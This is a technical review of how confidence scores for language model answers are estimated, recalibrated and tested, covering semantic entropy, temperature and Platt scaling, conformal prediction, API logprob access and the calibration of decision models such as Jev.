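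Entropy estimates are more sensitive to the number of samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured semantic entropy for formal specifications of 161 programming tasks. The average rose from 1.44 bits with 5 samples to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. A cutoff chosen with 30 samples would therefore flag too few answers if the developer later switched to 5.

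**Early stopping** uses more samples for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, keep a probability distribution over the possible values of the semantic entropy and update it after every sample. They stop when its variance falls below a chosen limit. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

Suppose a question has two possible meanings and, before sampling, every split of probability between them is equally likely. After three samples that agree, the ordinary estimate of the entropy is 0, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.42 because the other meaning is still possible. After ten samples that agree, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.25. Token probabilities can reduce the number of samples needed. If the first sampled string has a probability of 0.97, its meaning must have at least that probability,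 so the entropy is at most about 0.13 and further samples would add little.

Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the original semantic entropy with 59 percent of the samples on average, which would lower the price of a ten-sample estimate from $0.22 to about $0.13. But their estimator relies heavily on token probabilities and needs a small training set to estimate how many meanings a question tends to have. Users may also wait longer, since the software must process each sample before determining whether to draw another.

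**Single-pass scores** avoid sampling. Semantic token clustering, proposed by Cao and colleagues, groups the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. At each step it adds the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's cluster, so "TV" and "television" count together. It also includes in the sum tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows. Multiplying these sums over the answer gives a confidence score. The clusters are built once per model, which took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes.

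In the timing experiment, this method ranked answers better than semantic entropy and added less than a hundredth as much running time. The answer's plain probability alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.78, and clustering and matching raised it only to 0.81. The method clusters tokens without using context, so a token with two unrelated meanings can end up in the wrong group. It works well for short factual answers but cannot detect when two differently structured sentences mean the same thing.

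Another approach is to train a small model to predict how much sampled answers would vary. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, sampled ten answers for each training prompt and trained a random forest to predict their entropy from the token probabilities of one answer. This method needs no correctness labels and only one generation for each new prompt. But sampling ten answers for each of 2,000 training prompts would take 20,000 generations, which would cost $440 at the first example's price of $0.022 per generation.

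A predictor of this kind also misses the errors that sampling misses. When Bono and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to match table entries to a database, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times for 10 percent of the entries. Even a perfect imitation of ten-sample entropy would miss those errors.

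## Can the scores be recalibrated afterwards?

Recalibration can often correct a score that ranks answers well but is too high or too low, without changing the model. It works well and needs few labels when the questions resemble those used to fit the recalibration function, but it can make calibration worse on different questions.

### Three functions to fit

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T. A yes/no confidence of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Setting T = 2 halves that to 2.3, a confidence of 0.91, and lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.67. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5, even if answers with that score are right only 20 percent of the time.

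Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a constant b. Temperature scaling lacks only the constant, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers usually choose the temperature T, or a and b, to minimise log loss on the labelled answers.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers, without assuming a formula. Suppose answers with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right, wrong, right and right. The function can't decrease from 0.6 to 0.7, so it gives both scores the accuracy of those two answers, 0.5, and gives the other two scores a value of 1. Every new answer that scores 0.8 or more then gets a confidence of 1, based on two examples. Histogram binning is similar, but it replaces each score with the accuracy in a bin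 whose boundaries are fixed in advance.

More flexible functions need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* studied a model that chooses from a list of options. Temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 labels per group of questions, Platt scaling with about 20, histogram binning with 40 and isotonic regression with 80. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

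Other experiments rank the methods differently. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling did best in five of six comparisons, isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets, and temperature scaling did worst overall. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective and the other three methods about equally good. Temperature scaling is probably the safest choice with a dozen labelled examples, but it will fail if the scores need shifting as well as rescaling.

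The number of wrong answers among the labels also matters. If a model is right 94 percent of the time, 50 labelled answers contain only about three errors. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated five open-weight models on mathematics problems. They found that hard problems required fewer labels than easy ones because the models got more of them wrong. Fifty labels helped substantially on all their datasets.

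Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, address the extreme case, in which a developer has only questions that the model nearly always gets right. A probe trained on those questions gives confidence scores that are too high on hard ones. The researchers damaged a copy of the model so that it became unsure of easy questions, trained a probe on the copy's hidden states and applied it to the original model. This probe was notably better calibrated on hard questions and lost little on easy ones.

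### Rescaling tokens and rescaling answers

Temperature scaling can also act on the logits of every token, before the software computes the answer's score. This worked for Kadavath and colleagues because each answer was a single letter. In longer answers, the effect depends on length. Suppose each token is a choice between two options, with a probability of 0.99 for the chosen one. With T = 2, the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.91, but that of a ten-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.38. A single temperature can suit both only if longer answers happen to be wrong more often by a matching amount.

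Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, point out that tokens that carry facts are a small part of most text, so a temperature fitted to all tokens mainly suits the tokens that don't. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, different kinds of token also need different corrections.

The method adds a small network that reads the last hidden state and predicts a separate temperature for each token. The training loss favours a high probability for the model's top token if it matches the reference text, and equal probabilities across the vocabulary if it doesn't. The order of the candidate tokens at each position stays the same.

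The network was trained on general instructions and tested on other tasks. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it reduced ECE on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature reduced it to 0.270. On TruthfulQA, the network reduced ECE from 0.507 to 0.197, and the single temperature reduced it to 0.492. The single temperature was fitted to the same data as the network, so one fitted to exam answers might have done better. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, a single temperature was nearly as good as the network on ECE and had the better Brier score, 0.185 against 0.200.

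*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that the simpler method, using one temperature, outperformed adaptive scaling. It improved both the calibration and the ranking of scores based on the meanings of sampled answers. The paper's explanation is that adjusting each token separately can overfit to filler words. The earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues used a different score, the average token probability over one answer.

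### Why recalibration doesn't improve ranking

Applying a function that always increases to the finished score keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the formal proof. Isotonic regression can alter AUROC slightly because its flat steps create ties. A token temperature can change the order of answers because it adjusts the token probabilities before the software combines them into a score.

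If a score contains no information about errors, the best recalibration gives every answer the model's overall accuracy. Ma and colleagues' results for P(True) include a case close to this. For a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text, Platt scaling reduced ECE on GSM8K from 0.315 to 0.016, but the fitted slope was only 0.054. With the standard formula, this fit maps raw scores from 0.5 to 0.9999 to values between 0.61 and 0.72, around the model's accuracy of 65 percent, so the recalibrated score is well calibrated on average but nearly useless for finding errors.

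In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B gave its answer tokens an average probability of about 0.999 on GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, but was right 70 percent of the time. A temperature of 4.48 reduced ECE from 0.298 to 0.131, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.077. Most of the calibration error was therefore repairable, although Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't repair token probabilities that are nearly all close to 1, because the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise. ECE doesn't measure whether the recalibrated scores still separated right answers from wrong ones.

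### Errors that cancel out

A score can be calibrated across all questions combined but miscalibrated for every kind of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of confidence that is too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for citations in functional analysis.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the model's confidence was 0.22 too high on questions with twelve options and 0.05 too low on questions with three to five, yet its overall ECE was only 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature to each group reduced the average ECE within groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

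The paper also tested a system that aimed for at most 10 percent errors among the questions it answered. With the original scores and a single cutoff, it could answer 6.9 percent of questions. Recalibrating each group's scores raised this to 46.3 percent. Keeping the original scores and choosing a separate cutoff for each group gave 45.4 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

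Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap:

P(correct | confidence = p, answer in group g) = p, for every p and every g.

The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level where the gap between confidence and accuracy adds the most to the overall calibration error, then shifts the confidences there by the size of the gap. It repeats this until all the gaps are small. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering embeddings of the prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them. Small groups made the algorithm fit noise, so the researchers corrected only larger groups and stopped when the error on separate data no longer fell.

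The gain over simpler methods was small. On MMLU, averaged over four models, the Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.225. A two-parameter correction similar to Platt scaling, which doesn't use groups, reached 0.228.

Correcting a score by group helps more when the groups add information that the score lacks. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) started from a score already corrected by topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70 to 80 percent, the average confidence was 76.1 percent and the accuracy was 74.7 percent. But answers whose written reasoning considered several plausible options were right 50.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the others. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's confidence by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four question sets.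 Because this correction moves answers with the same score in different directions, it can improve ranking, which an increasing function of the score cannot do.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the right option at least 80 percent of the time. The developer has nine labelled multiple-choice questions, and the model's probabilities for the right options were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The developer takes the eighth highest, 0.30, as the cutoff and includes every option with at least that probability. If a new question's options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

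The rule works even if the raw probabilities aren't calibrated, because the new question is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten questions are ranked by the probability of the right option. In eight of those places, the right option has a probability that meets the cutoff. In general, with n labelled questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the value in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

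This argument requires exchangeable data, meaning every order of the ten questions is equally likely, as when they are drawn independently from one source. The guarantee also holds only on average, so sets could contain the right option for 95 percent of geography questions but only 65 percent of medical ones. A set with a single option may still be wrong.

A poor score makes the sets large. If the probabilities were unrelated to the right answer, each option would need an 80 percent chance of inclusion, so a set would hold 3.2 of four options on average. A system that answers only when one option remains would then abstain most of the time. For a free-form answer that is either right or wrong, Detommaso and colleagues note that the only useful sets are "right", "wrong" and "either", which are less informative than a probability.

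The method can be more useful when there is a natural way to measure the distance between answers. Kumar and colleagues used it to draw a disk around each click that an agent predicted on a screenshot. Scaling the disks by a calibrated uncertainty score shrank their radii by 40 to 60 percent.

### What happens when the data change

Suppose a developer fits a recalibration function on questions where 80 percent of the model's answers are right, then uses it on questions where only 40 percent are. If the raw scores are distributed much as before, the average confidence will still be about 0.8, and ECE will be at least about 0.4. If only the proportion of right answers has changed, rescaling the odds corrects this, as it would for Capital One's probe, but the developer needs to know the new accuracy.

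Ma and colleagues' experiment is close to this example, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 82 percent of GSM8K problems and 35 percent of GSMHard problems. They fitted functions to the average probability of the answer tokens on one set and applied them to the other. The table gives the resulting ECEs, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model and test set | Raw | Isotonic, same set | Isotonic, other set | Temperature, same set | Temperature, other set |
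|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 | 0.091 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 | 0.131 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.044 | 0.051 |

Both models were overconfident on both sets, so the mild correction learned on easy problems helped a little on hard ones, but the correction learned on hard problems was usually too strong for easy ones. Using one model's temperature on another could be even worse. Applying Qwen's GSM8K temperature to Llama raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, and is the ECE it would have if its confidence in every answer were 0.

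Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers between tasks with 13 models that judged whether other models' answers were correct. The judges stated their confidence as a number, so these weren't token probabilities, but the same recalibration functions apply. In the main experiment, Platt scaling fitted on one task gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence in 34 percent of transfers. Temperature scaling did so in 13 percent, or 9 percent with 16 labels from the new task. With those labels, the ECE still averaged 0.254, compared with 0.393 for the raw scores, though much of the remaining error may be noise because each test had only 24 answers.

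Models that were better judges gained less from corrections fitted on other tasks. Among four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55 percent of transfers. Better probabilities also didn't always lead to better decisions. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the cutoff and raised the average cost of decisions from 0.507 to 0.728.

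Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. If two tasks produce identical unlabelled data, but 25 percent of answers are right on one and 75 percent on the other, any single confidence is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of them.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, and it can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings didn't match, the average was 63.9 percent and the worst case was 50.8 percent. On another dataset, MobileActions, the average drop was only a few percentage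 points.

One remedy is to give more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this with prompt embeddings. When the labelled and new questions came from different MMLU subjects, its prediction sets contained the right answer more often than standard conformal sets did. Afrin and Shihab found no benefit from weighting when they fitted Platt scaling on one task and applied it to another. Their tasks shared so little vocabulary that no labelled question resembled the new ones, while MMLU subjects probably overlap more.

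### A cheap repair or a temporary one?

One argument for treating poor calibration as a minor fault is that fixing it takes little work. Labelling 300 answers at three minutes each takes 15 hours, and in Ma and colleagues' experiment recalibration cut the ECE from 0.62 to 0.06. On this view, a high raw ECE mostly reflects a skipped recalibration step, and researchers should recalibrate all methods before comparing them. Liu and colleagues found that better uncertainty estimates led to better calibration after recalibration, which suggests that ranking is a more basic quality than calibration.

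The opposing view is that a recalibration works only for the model, the set of questions and even the serving settings it was fitted on. This is a strong objection to publishing a single temperature for a model and expecting it to work everywhere, but a weaker objection to recalibration by a company that answers the same kind of question every day and can label a fresh sample each month.

It is hard for that company to know when to refit. A sample of 16 labeled answers will usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 80 to 40 percent, but reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent takes around a thousand. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy rises in some groups and falls in others. Recalibration therefore takes little effort where the questions are stable and someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is least dependable for a general assistant whose users keep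 bringing it new subjects.

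## What do API providers show of a model's internals, and why do they withhold the rest?

Recalibration starts from a raw score, and the provider of a closed model decides which scores its customers can compute. At the end of 2026, the strongest closed models mostly return text without token probabilities. Some cheaper models and many hosts of open-weight models return a few logprobs per token. No frontier provider's API returns hidden states, so customers can't use a probe, EigenScore or Mahalanobis distance on the model that wrote the answer. Since September 2026, several companies have offered models that return a probability for every answer on a fixed list.

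### Access by provider

OpenAI provides logprobs only when the model doesn't reason before it answers. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model supports neither logprobs nor a custom sampling temperature. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request can include logprobs only if it sets the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. A customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore loses logprobs. The restriction probably still applies to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, because their changelog entry listed changes to preserved reasoning and to instructions but none to logprobs.

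Logprobs have also failed on models that were supposed to return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had started to return 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The user who opened the thread had been getting logprobs from GPT-5.2 until a few days earlier, so an application that relied on them could have broken without warning.

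Anthropic has never returned logprobs for its Claude models. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later withdrew them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for most other providers. It covers OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, where each combination of model and provider is a separate endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints and got a correct response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23 percent) returned them.

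| Provider | Logprobs returned | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | late 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | late 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude | none | late 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | for 2.5 Pro, later withdrawn | late 2026 |
| xAI | 8 per token | 2025 |
| Azure, Fireworks | 5 per token | 2025 |
| DeepSeek and other hosts that offer them | 20 per token | 2025 |
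| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | the whole vocabulary | any time |

The 23 percent figure is based on endpoints rather than usage, so an open-weight model that six companies host counts six times, while a closed model with far more users may count once. The test also requested only one token of output. OpenAI began rejecting such short requests for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter on 24 September 2025, and an endpoint that rejects them counts as unreachable even if it supports logprobs.

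### What a few logprobs can't provide

The logprob of each chosen token is enough to compute sequence probability, perplexity and the minimum token probability. Entropy also requires the logprobs of the alternative tokens, and an API that returns only five of them can leave out most of the uncertainty.

Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The other 0.40 is spread over tokens the customer can't see, none of which can have a probability above 0.02, so the entropy is at least 2.49 nats. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it could be as high as 5.90. Software that rescales the five visible probabilities to add up to 1 would get 1.04, less than half the lowest possible value. When the model is confident, the hidden tokens hardly matter. If the top five have a combined probability of 0.999, the rest add at most about 0.02 to the entropy.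 Truncation therefore distorts entropy most at uncertain tokens, where the score is most useful.

The APIs in the survey return logprobs only for the tokens of the response, so a customer can't get the model's probability for a sentence written by someone else. This rules out Holtzman and colleagues' correction for rare wordings, which needs an option's probability after a neutral prompt. It also rules out the full version of UQAC, which has to evaluate altered reasoning chains. A customer can get around this by labelling the options with letters, because the logprobs for the first token then cover several options. This works for a question with four options, but even 20 logprobs can't cover 77 options.

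Under OpenAI's rule, customers can have reasoning or logprobs, but not both. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra's logprobs describe the answer it gives without reasoning, which may be wrong more often than its answer after reasoning. Losing the logprobs for reasoned answers may matter less than it appears, since an answer's probability after a chain of thought tends to be near 1. GPT-6 Astra's fixed temperature affects even methods that need only text, because customers can't control how much the sampled answers vary.

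Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. This happens partly because a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, where they slightly affect each other's arithmetic, and partly because successive requests may run on different hardware. An answer whose score is close to a cutoff may therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

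Larger, lasting shifts suggest that the provider has changed the model or the way it runs. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They couldn't confirm the changes, because two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two others didn't reply. Any of the suspected changes could have invalidated a customer's recalibration.

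Customers can use the same logprobs to detect such changes cheaply. In a test with 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, comparing the logprobs of one output token distinguished altered from original models with an AUROC of 0.915, versus 0.878 for comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions. Detecting a change doesn't show whether calibration has become worse, but customers can use it to decide when to label a fresh sample.

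### Why providers withhold logprobs

OpenAI announced the restriction on GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason, so its motives have to be inferred.

Providers probably withhold token probabilities partly to make distillation harder. In distillation, a rival trains its own model to imitate a stronger one, and that model learns more per example from token probabilities than from text. The word "Canberra" gives it one token to copy, while probabilities of 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.4 for "Sydney" also show how close the alternative came. It would make sense to protect the most expensive models first, and Astra is one of the two GPT-6 models without logprobs. But withholding logprobs doesn't prevent distillation, because text alone can be enough, as when DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on reasoning text from R1.

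A second motive is to keep details of the model secret. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Finlayson and colleagues and one by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that logprobs from an API can reveal the size of a model's hidden state and information about its final layer. This is possible because the model computes its logits from the final hidden state, a much shorter vector, so the logits contain some information about the model's structure. Other research has used logprobs to recover parts of a prompt, which matters to companies that keep their instructions to a model confidential. These risks would justify limiting logprobs on every model, yet OpenAI still returns them for three of its five GPT-6 models when reasoning is off.

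A third explanation that fits that pattern is that OpenAI treats logprobs as incompatible with reasoning. The forum thread quotes an error message to that effect for the original GPT-5 models. A provider that hides a model's reasoning also has to hide the logprobs of the reasoning tokens, because a list of logprobs would include the tokens themselves. But hiding the reasoning doesn't explain why OpenAI also withholds logprobs for the visible answer.

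Finally, logprobs let outsiders detect changes a provider hasn't announced. Some providers may prefer to avoid that, though there is no direct evidence that this has influenced any decision. None of these reasons stopped xAI from returning logprobs for all of its models on OpenRouter in 2025.

### Probabilities for fixed answers

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, the classifier whose calibration Molas disputes. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* reports that about 2,000 GitHub projects were using the model within a week, and that Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI were soon building models of the same basic design. Such models are usually called decision models or System One models.

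A customer sends Jev a text or a structured record with one or more questions, and Jev returns probabilities without writing any text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of question: Choice, with up to 255 options; Score, with 2 to 10 ordered levels; and Noul, which is yes-or-no. Because the customer lists the options in advance, probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer, and Jev returns a probability for every option instead of only the top few.

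For Choice and Score questions, Jev also returns a confidence value, which customers could easily mistake for the chance that the answer is right. For K options with a highest probability of p, the confidence is (Kp − 1)/(K − 1). This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If the most likely of four options has a probability of 0.70, the confidence is 0.60. With 77 options, the two numbers are almost equal.

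OpenAI released a competitor, the Decisions API, in beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, accepts images as well as text, and allows up to 400 questions per request. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the example of a customer who complains of being charged twice. The model assigns the complaint to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. Jev's formula would give the same confidence if there were four options, so OpenAI may be using it too.

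Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decisions API charges $0.10, and neither charges for output. The Decisions API doesn't restore what OpenAI withheld from users of its strongest models. GPT-6 Luna already returned logprobs with reasoning off, and the Decisions API gives no probabilities for free-form text or for answers from GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests of Jev's calibration

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities, which he attributes to a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. But he explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination rather than calibration.

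TypeSafe's evaluation compared Jev with the average of two frontier language models, as *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it also didn't measure calibration against correct answers. If those two models are overconfident, a model that matches them will do well in the comparison and be overconfident too.

Independent researchers have since tested Jev against labelled data. Deußer and colleagues sent it 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) used messages from 77 categories. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes in Texas.

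| Test | Main error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues, Choice questions | overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets | 0.028 |
| Deußer and colleagues, one yes-or-no question per text | slightly underconfident about "yes" | 0.052 |
| Deußer and colleagues, many yes-or-no questions per text | "yes" far too probable | 0.168 |
| Islam, bank messages | overconfident | 0.086 |
| *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, crash reports | underconfident | 0.023 |

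The ECE of 0.028 is a very good result, but it makes Jev's calibration look more uniform than it is. Three large datasets supply 63 percent of the answers, and the unweighted average over the 22 datasets is 0.061. ECE was highest where Jev was least accurate, reaching 0.279 on a set of emotion labels. The crash-report figure also needs some care, because most reports don't mention most of the factors. Many of the probabilities were therefore close to 0, where a low error is easy to achieve.

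The worst result in the table came when Deußer and colleagues asked Jev about many labels for one text, such as 28 emotions, because Jev answered each question separately, without accounting for how few emotions usually apply (one or two). Its average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1 percent of the labels applied. The probabilities still gave a good ranking. On a set of unfair contract terms, choosing a cutoff for each label from 1,000 training examples raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

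Deußer and colleagues also sent the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with reasoning turned off. They gave each option a short code and read the probabilities of the codes from a single pass. Averaged over 33 datasets, the ECE was 0.075 for Qwen and 0.074 for Jev. A second open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B, averaged 0.184 and was badly overconfident. A customer with access to logprobs can therefore get probabilities about as well calibrated as Jev's from some ordinary language models, but not all. Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, and its main run cost $9.15. Qwen took 17.4 GPU-hours, which would cost about $52 at $3 an hour, though more efficient software would probably lower that.

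Jev may do less well on new questions than it did in some tests. On MMLU, it did better on subjects that require calculation than on the others, while both open-weight models did worse on those subjects. TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness of Jev, so Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw MMLU questions in training, although they couldn't confirm this.

Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new questions whose right answers follow from rules given to the model. Jev was underconfident on every question in their main calibration test, although its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as any other tested model's did. But it didn't always detect when information was missing. In one test, the researchers removed a line about the customer's service tier, which left two priority levels equally plausible.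 Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89.

Underconfidence can make decisions worse even when the top answer is right. Suppose a support ticket has a 95 percent chance of being medium priority and a 5 percent chance of being high, but a model returns 0.60 and 0.40. If rating a ticket too low costs $2 and rating it too high costs $1, the expected cost under the model's probabilities is $0.80 for "medium" and $0.60 for "high", so the software picks "high". Under the true probabilities, the expected costs are $0.10 and $0.95, so "medium" is the better choice. Sharma and colleagues found that using Jev's probabilities with unequal costs could be worse than taking its top answer.

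These tests don't show how well the Decisions API is calibrated. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that OpenAI's model ranked eighth and fourteenth on two indexes of decision models, but neither rank measures calibration. Even results for Jev are hard to compare. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews 17 earlier evaluations and notes that most used their own prompts and option texts, so a difference between two evaluations' results may have nothing to do with the model.

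### Can a provider calibrate for data it never sees?

Molas objects that one set of probabilities can't suit customers whose data differ, and this objection applies to all these services. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) likewise treats calibration as something to measure for each dataset and deployment, because an interface can return probabilities that aren't calibrated.

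Customers can describe their data in the request, as the provider could point out, but Jev's handling of chance suggests that it can't be relied on to use such descriptions. If a company states that 70 percent of its messages with invoices are spam, a good model could take that into account and return different probabilities for different companies. Molas cites an example in which Jev gave a fair coin a probability of 0.92 of landing heads. Islam describes a similar test with 400 rolls of a fair die, in which Jev chose face 1 every time with an average probability of 82.9 percent and was right 19 percent of the time. In both cases, the correct probabilities followed directly from the prompts. These are stress tests, and few customers ask such questions, but they count against the idea that describing the data is enough.

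The objection means that good calibration can't be guaranteed, but it is still possible in practice. Jev's ECE was at most 0.05 on 14 of the 22 Choice datasets, without any adjustment. A new customer can't know beforehand whether its data will resemble those 14 or the other eight.

Checking a model's calibration costs little apart from the labels. Islam's API calls cost $0.094. Jev's average confidence was 88.1 percent and its accuracy was 79.5 percent. These results are close to the accuracy and ECE that Deußer and colleagues measured on the full test set for the same task. Fitting one temperature on 50 labels lowered the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Platt scaling cut the error from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Snowflake, which has its own decision model, also advises customers in *Measure,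 Don't Guess* to choose cutoffs from their own labelled data. Its example uses 300 complaints to choose a cutoff and 3,000 others to test it.

Recalibration can't recover information that the returned probabilities lack. Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2 percent of Islam's messages. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so some of these zeros may be small probabilities rounded down. Temperature scaling leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and changing the cutoff or taking the second choice won't recover a category whose probability is 0. The 41 percent of Islam's answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5 percent of the time, so that confidence was only slightly too high.

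A recalibration also applies only to the question wording used to fit it. When Sharma and colleagues reworded a priority rule without changing its meaning or trying to mislead the model, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. A company that edits its question or renames an option should therefore label a new sample, even if its customers and the model are unchanged.

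## What can be estimated without access to the internals, and how well?

A customer who gets only text from a closed model can ask it how confident it is, compare several of its answers, run an answer through an open-weight model, or use a separate model trained to predict errors. The trained predictor has the best published results, although part of its success comes from recognising hard questions. The methods rank differently from one closed model to the next, so tests on open-weight models are a poor basis for choosing among them.

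### Asking the model for a number

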